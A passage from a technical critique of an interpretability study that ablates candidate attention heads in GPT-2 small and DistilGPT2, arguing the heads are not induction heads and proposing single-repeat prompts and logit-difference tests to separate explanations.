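In DistilGPT2, ablating the candidate heads did about seven times as much damage as ablating random heads on copying, but less than twice as much on arithmetic. The contrast was 0.492, and no random set matched it ($p = 0.001$). The model got 90% of the copying prompts right and again failed every sum. The faulty ablation was just as uninformative as before, with a correlation of 0.001, and the two top-five lists shared no heads.

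The two models are related, though. Hugging Face's *DistilGPT-2 model checkpoint* describes the second as a "student" distilled from GPT-2, meaning it was trained to imitate the larger model's predictions. Success in both would therefore have been weaker evidence than success in two unrelated models. The relation also makes the difference in their results more surprising, and Huang does not explain it.

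DistilGPT2's five heads pass both comparisons, but that doesn't make them induction heads. Three of them (0.1, 0.7 and 0.9) are in the first layer, so they can't receive input from a previous-token head. They may, for example, help the model process English words, which would matter for the copying prompts but hardly at all for "7+5=".

### The wrong heads for an induction circuit

The same argument applies to heads 0.0, 0.7 and 0.10 in GPT-2 small. Other researchers have studied induction in this model closely, and their lists of induction heads look quite different.

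| Source | Induction heads | Previous-token heads |
|---|---|---|
| *Interpretability in the Wild* | 5.5, 6.9 and, less clearly, 5.8, 5.9 | 2.2, 4.11 |
| *The Communication Map of a Transformer* | 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.2, 7.10 | 4.11 |
| Manvi and Tajreen (heads that recur in their routes) | 5.5, 5.8 | 4.11 |

None of Huang's candidates appears in the table. The closest match is head 0.10, a duplicate-token head in *Interpretability in the Wild*. Such a head could plausibly help with a task full of repeated words.

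One reason for the mismatch is redundancy, which can hide induction heads from single ablations, as it did in Singh and colleagues' model. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, replacing the outputs of all five induction heads with averages removed 60.8% of the model's gain from copying. A group of 30 heads that includes those five accounted for 94.7%, although most of the others did almost nothing when ablated alone. Matched random groups accounted for 1.9%.

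Zeroing a head in the first two layers can also do general damage. The map, which compares the directions each component writes to with those later components read from, shows that many later heads can read what these early heads write. Zeroing one therefore changes the input to much of the network, and zero is an unusual input. Huang did not repeat the test with mean or resampled outputs, which might have reduced the damage.

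The map gives little evidence that the first layer mainly supplies input to the induction heads. On average, first-layer heads align less than expected by chance with the heads of layers 1 to 7, where the induction heads are, and more than expected by chance with the last two attention layers and the final conversion to logits. But an average over many pairs is weak evidence about any one head. The map also shows which connections the weights allow, and these may differ from the ones the model uses on these prompts.

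Huang ranks causal claims by strength, from correlation up to a mechanistic role, and places the GPT-2 result in the middle, as a reproducible effect of an intervention. The next level up is a specific contribution to copying, which the result does not support because the heads failed the contrast. Huang does not claim that the five heads perform induction, which seems right.

### What the arithmetic prompts can test

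Arithmetic is a useful control because a head that only performs induction should have no effect on a prompt like "Q: 7+5=". Ablating the candidate heads raises the loss on arithmetic by 0.273 nats, which is evidence that they do more than induction, though it is much harder to say what else they do.

The change in score can't reflect a loss of the ability to add, because GPT-2 small can't add on these prompts. All the sums lie between 2 and 40, and guessing uniformly within that range would give a log-probability of −3.7, far better than GPT-2 small's −7.44. The model evidently gives most of its probability to tokens that could not be the answer, and an ablation could change the score just by making numbers less likely after an equals sign.

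A low starting point can also make a generic disturbance look specific to copying. If a disturbance multiplies every logit by a factor $s$ slightly below 1, the log-probability of a token $w$ changes by approximately

$$\Delta \log p_w \approx -(1-s)\,(\log p_w + H)$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the model's prediction. Suppose $H$ is 3 nats on both tasks and all logits shrink by 10%. The correct word on a copying prompt, which starts at −0.83, loses about 0.22 nats. The answer to a sum, which starts at −7.44, gains about 0.44, because flattening the distribution helps improbable tokens. The contrast would be 0.66, larger than any that Huang measured, without any effect specific to copying.

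The five heads in GPT-2 small reduced both scores, so shrinkage alone cannot explain the results. But shrinkage combined with other damage could still inflate the contrast in both GPT-2 small and DistilGPT2.

Even with a better starting score, a general copying head or a duplicate-token head could pass the test as easily as an induction head, because the sums contain no repeated list.

### Prompts that would separate the explanations

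The copying prompts allow strategies other than induction. The answer is always four positions before the end of the prompt, so a head that always looked that far back would find it without matching anything. The answer is also the only word in the list that hasn't yet appeared a second time, so the model could find it by elimination, much as it completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

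Repeating just one word removes both shortcuts. After "river stone cloud apple . stone", induction predicts "cloud". If the repeated word varies between the first, second and third in the list, the distance to the answer varies too. "River", "cloud" and "apple" have each appeared once, so elimination cannot choose between them. A suitable logit difference is

$$\mathrm{LD} = \ell_{\text{cloud}} - \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\ell_{\text{river}} + \ell_{\text{apple}})$$

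General copying cancels out here, but not in the log-probability that Huang used.

Control prompts could swap "cloud" and "apple", end with a word outside the list, such as "glass", or replace the sums with known pairs such as "Barack" and "Obama". GPT-2 small will probably do worse with one repeated word than with three, so a researcher would need to measure its baseline performance before ablating anything.

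A simple first experiment would be to run heads 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.2 and 7.10 through the same tests as Huang's five, ablating each set one head at a time and then all together. Other researchers identified these heads from their attention, so the procedure doesn't guarantee that they will beat the random sets. If they form the core of an induction circuit, ablating them together should greatly reduce the logit difference on the target prompts and leave "Barack" almost unchanged. If ablating Huang's five is mainly disruptive, it should harm results on both.
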